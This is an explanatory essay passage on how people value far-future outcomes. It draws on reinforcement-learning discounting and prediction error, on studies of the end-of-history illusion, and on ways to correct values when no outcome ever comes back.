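People can also agree on a phrase but disagree about the world it describes. Suppose the student and her brother each rate the phrase "a just society in 300 years" 8 out of 10, and each values the whole thought at the average of that rating and their rating of the scene they picture. She pictures a fishing town where everyone owns an equal share of the boats, and rates it 7. He pictures a city where the courts are fair and people keep whatever they earn, and also rates it 7. Both value the thought at 7.5, so they seem to agree.

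But suppose each would give the other's scene only a 3. If the brother described his city to her as a just society, she would give it a 5.5, with 2.5 points coming from the label. Neither scene contains information about the distant future, since her town comes from a childhood holiday and his city from television.

Their reactions also ignore the delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a reward 300 years away counts for about one fifty-trillionth of the same reward today. A learner that passed value back year by year would hardly care about it. The student cares because she reacts to the fishing town as if it were in front of her, so the strength of her feeling doesn't reflect how far in the future the town is. She could discount less steeply, but then small faults in her world model could distort the value much more.

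### Changes in one's own tastes

When people judge a distant future, they also use the tastes they have today. In studies published in 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about changes in their personality, values or preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. People generally predicted less change than people ten years older reported, a pattern the researchers called the end-of-history illusion.

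They also asked people about concerts. On average, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

Critics point out that the predictions and the reports came from different people, so nobody's prediction was compared with what later happened to that person. The older people may also have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers had a partial answer for personality, because a separate survey had tested the same adults about ten years apart. It found about as much change as people in the new study remembered, and more than others predicted.

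A more basic problem is that predicting no change can be the best guess even for someone who thinks she might change. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% chance of changing their favourite band within ten years. If we ask whether they will still have the same favourite, each should say yes, because that is more likely. Ten years later, about 40 will have a new favourite, although nobody made a mistake. This objection is weaker for the concert tickets, since someone who saw a 40% chance of losing interest should offer less. A better test would be to ask people how likely they are to change, then follow them for ten years.

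So it is unclear how much people underestimate change when they think about it carefully. But an imagined backup uses the feeling that a scene produces today, so the student could be sure that her tastes will change, and the value she learns for the career could still leave that change out. Her future tastes hardly matter for the fishing town, because other people will have to live there.

### When no result comes back

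Mistakes about next week don't usually last. Suppose the student expects a Saturday trip to the rock pools to be worth 8, and it turns out to be worth 5, a prediction error of −3. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a trip every week, only about a tenth of her original mistake remains after ten trips.

She will discover any mistakes about a career much more slowly. She will find out about the courses within a year, but about research only after several years, and about the job itself only after she has put in ten.

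An outcome after her death will never correct her. As she keeps imagining the fishing town, her prediction errors will shrink to zero whether or not the value she learns is correct. To find her mistakes, she has to use something other than the outcome.

Argument can expose contradictions and vague words. If her brother asks what happens in her town to someone who won't fish, she may find she wants two incompatible things. Byrnes recommends this kind of question about specifics. But he also thinks every step of moral reasoning depends on how good or bad the thoughts involved seem, so an argument can pass on a mistaken reaction as easily as a sound one. Argument also can't supply missing facts about how such a town would work.

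Other people's experience can correct her picture of what something is like to live with. People who have owned boats jointly, for example, could tell her how often they quarrelled over repairs. Nobody can give her a similar report about living in the society of 300 years from now. Other people's reports are less useful for anything that depends on technology or customs that don't exist yet.

The student can use history to correct her expectations about what leads to what, because it records how earlier plans turned out. She can also see how much people leave out when they imagine the future. Someone who pictured a just society 300 years ago might have imagined a kinder king and lower rents, without considering that women might vote. She can infer that her own picture probably has similar gaps, but she can't learn from history what they are.

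Intermediate results come closest to ordinary feedback. *Prospective thinking scenario planning meets neuroscience* (McKiernan, 2016) quotes an account of a computerised planning system that Royal Dutch Shell began using in 1965. The system projected six years ahead and got a lot wrong even within that period. Shell could discover the errors as those years passed. Similarly, a five-year trial of shared boats in one town could show whether people maintain the boats and are content. Under the one-step rule, the trial would correct the reward and show which situation came next. The value of that next situation would still depend on 295 years that nobody had seen.
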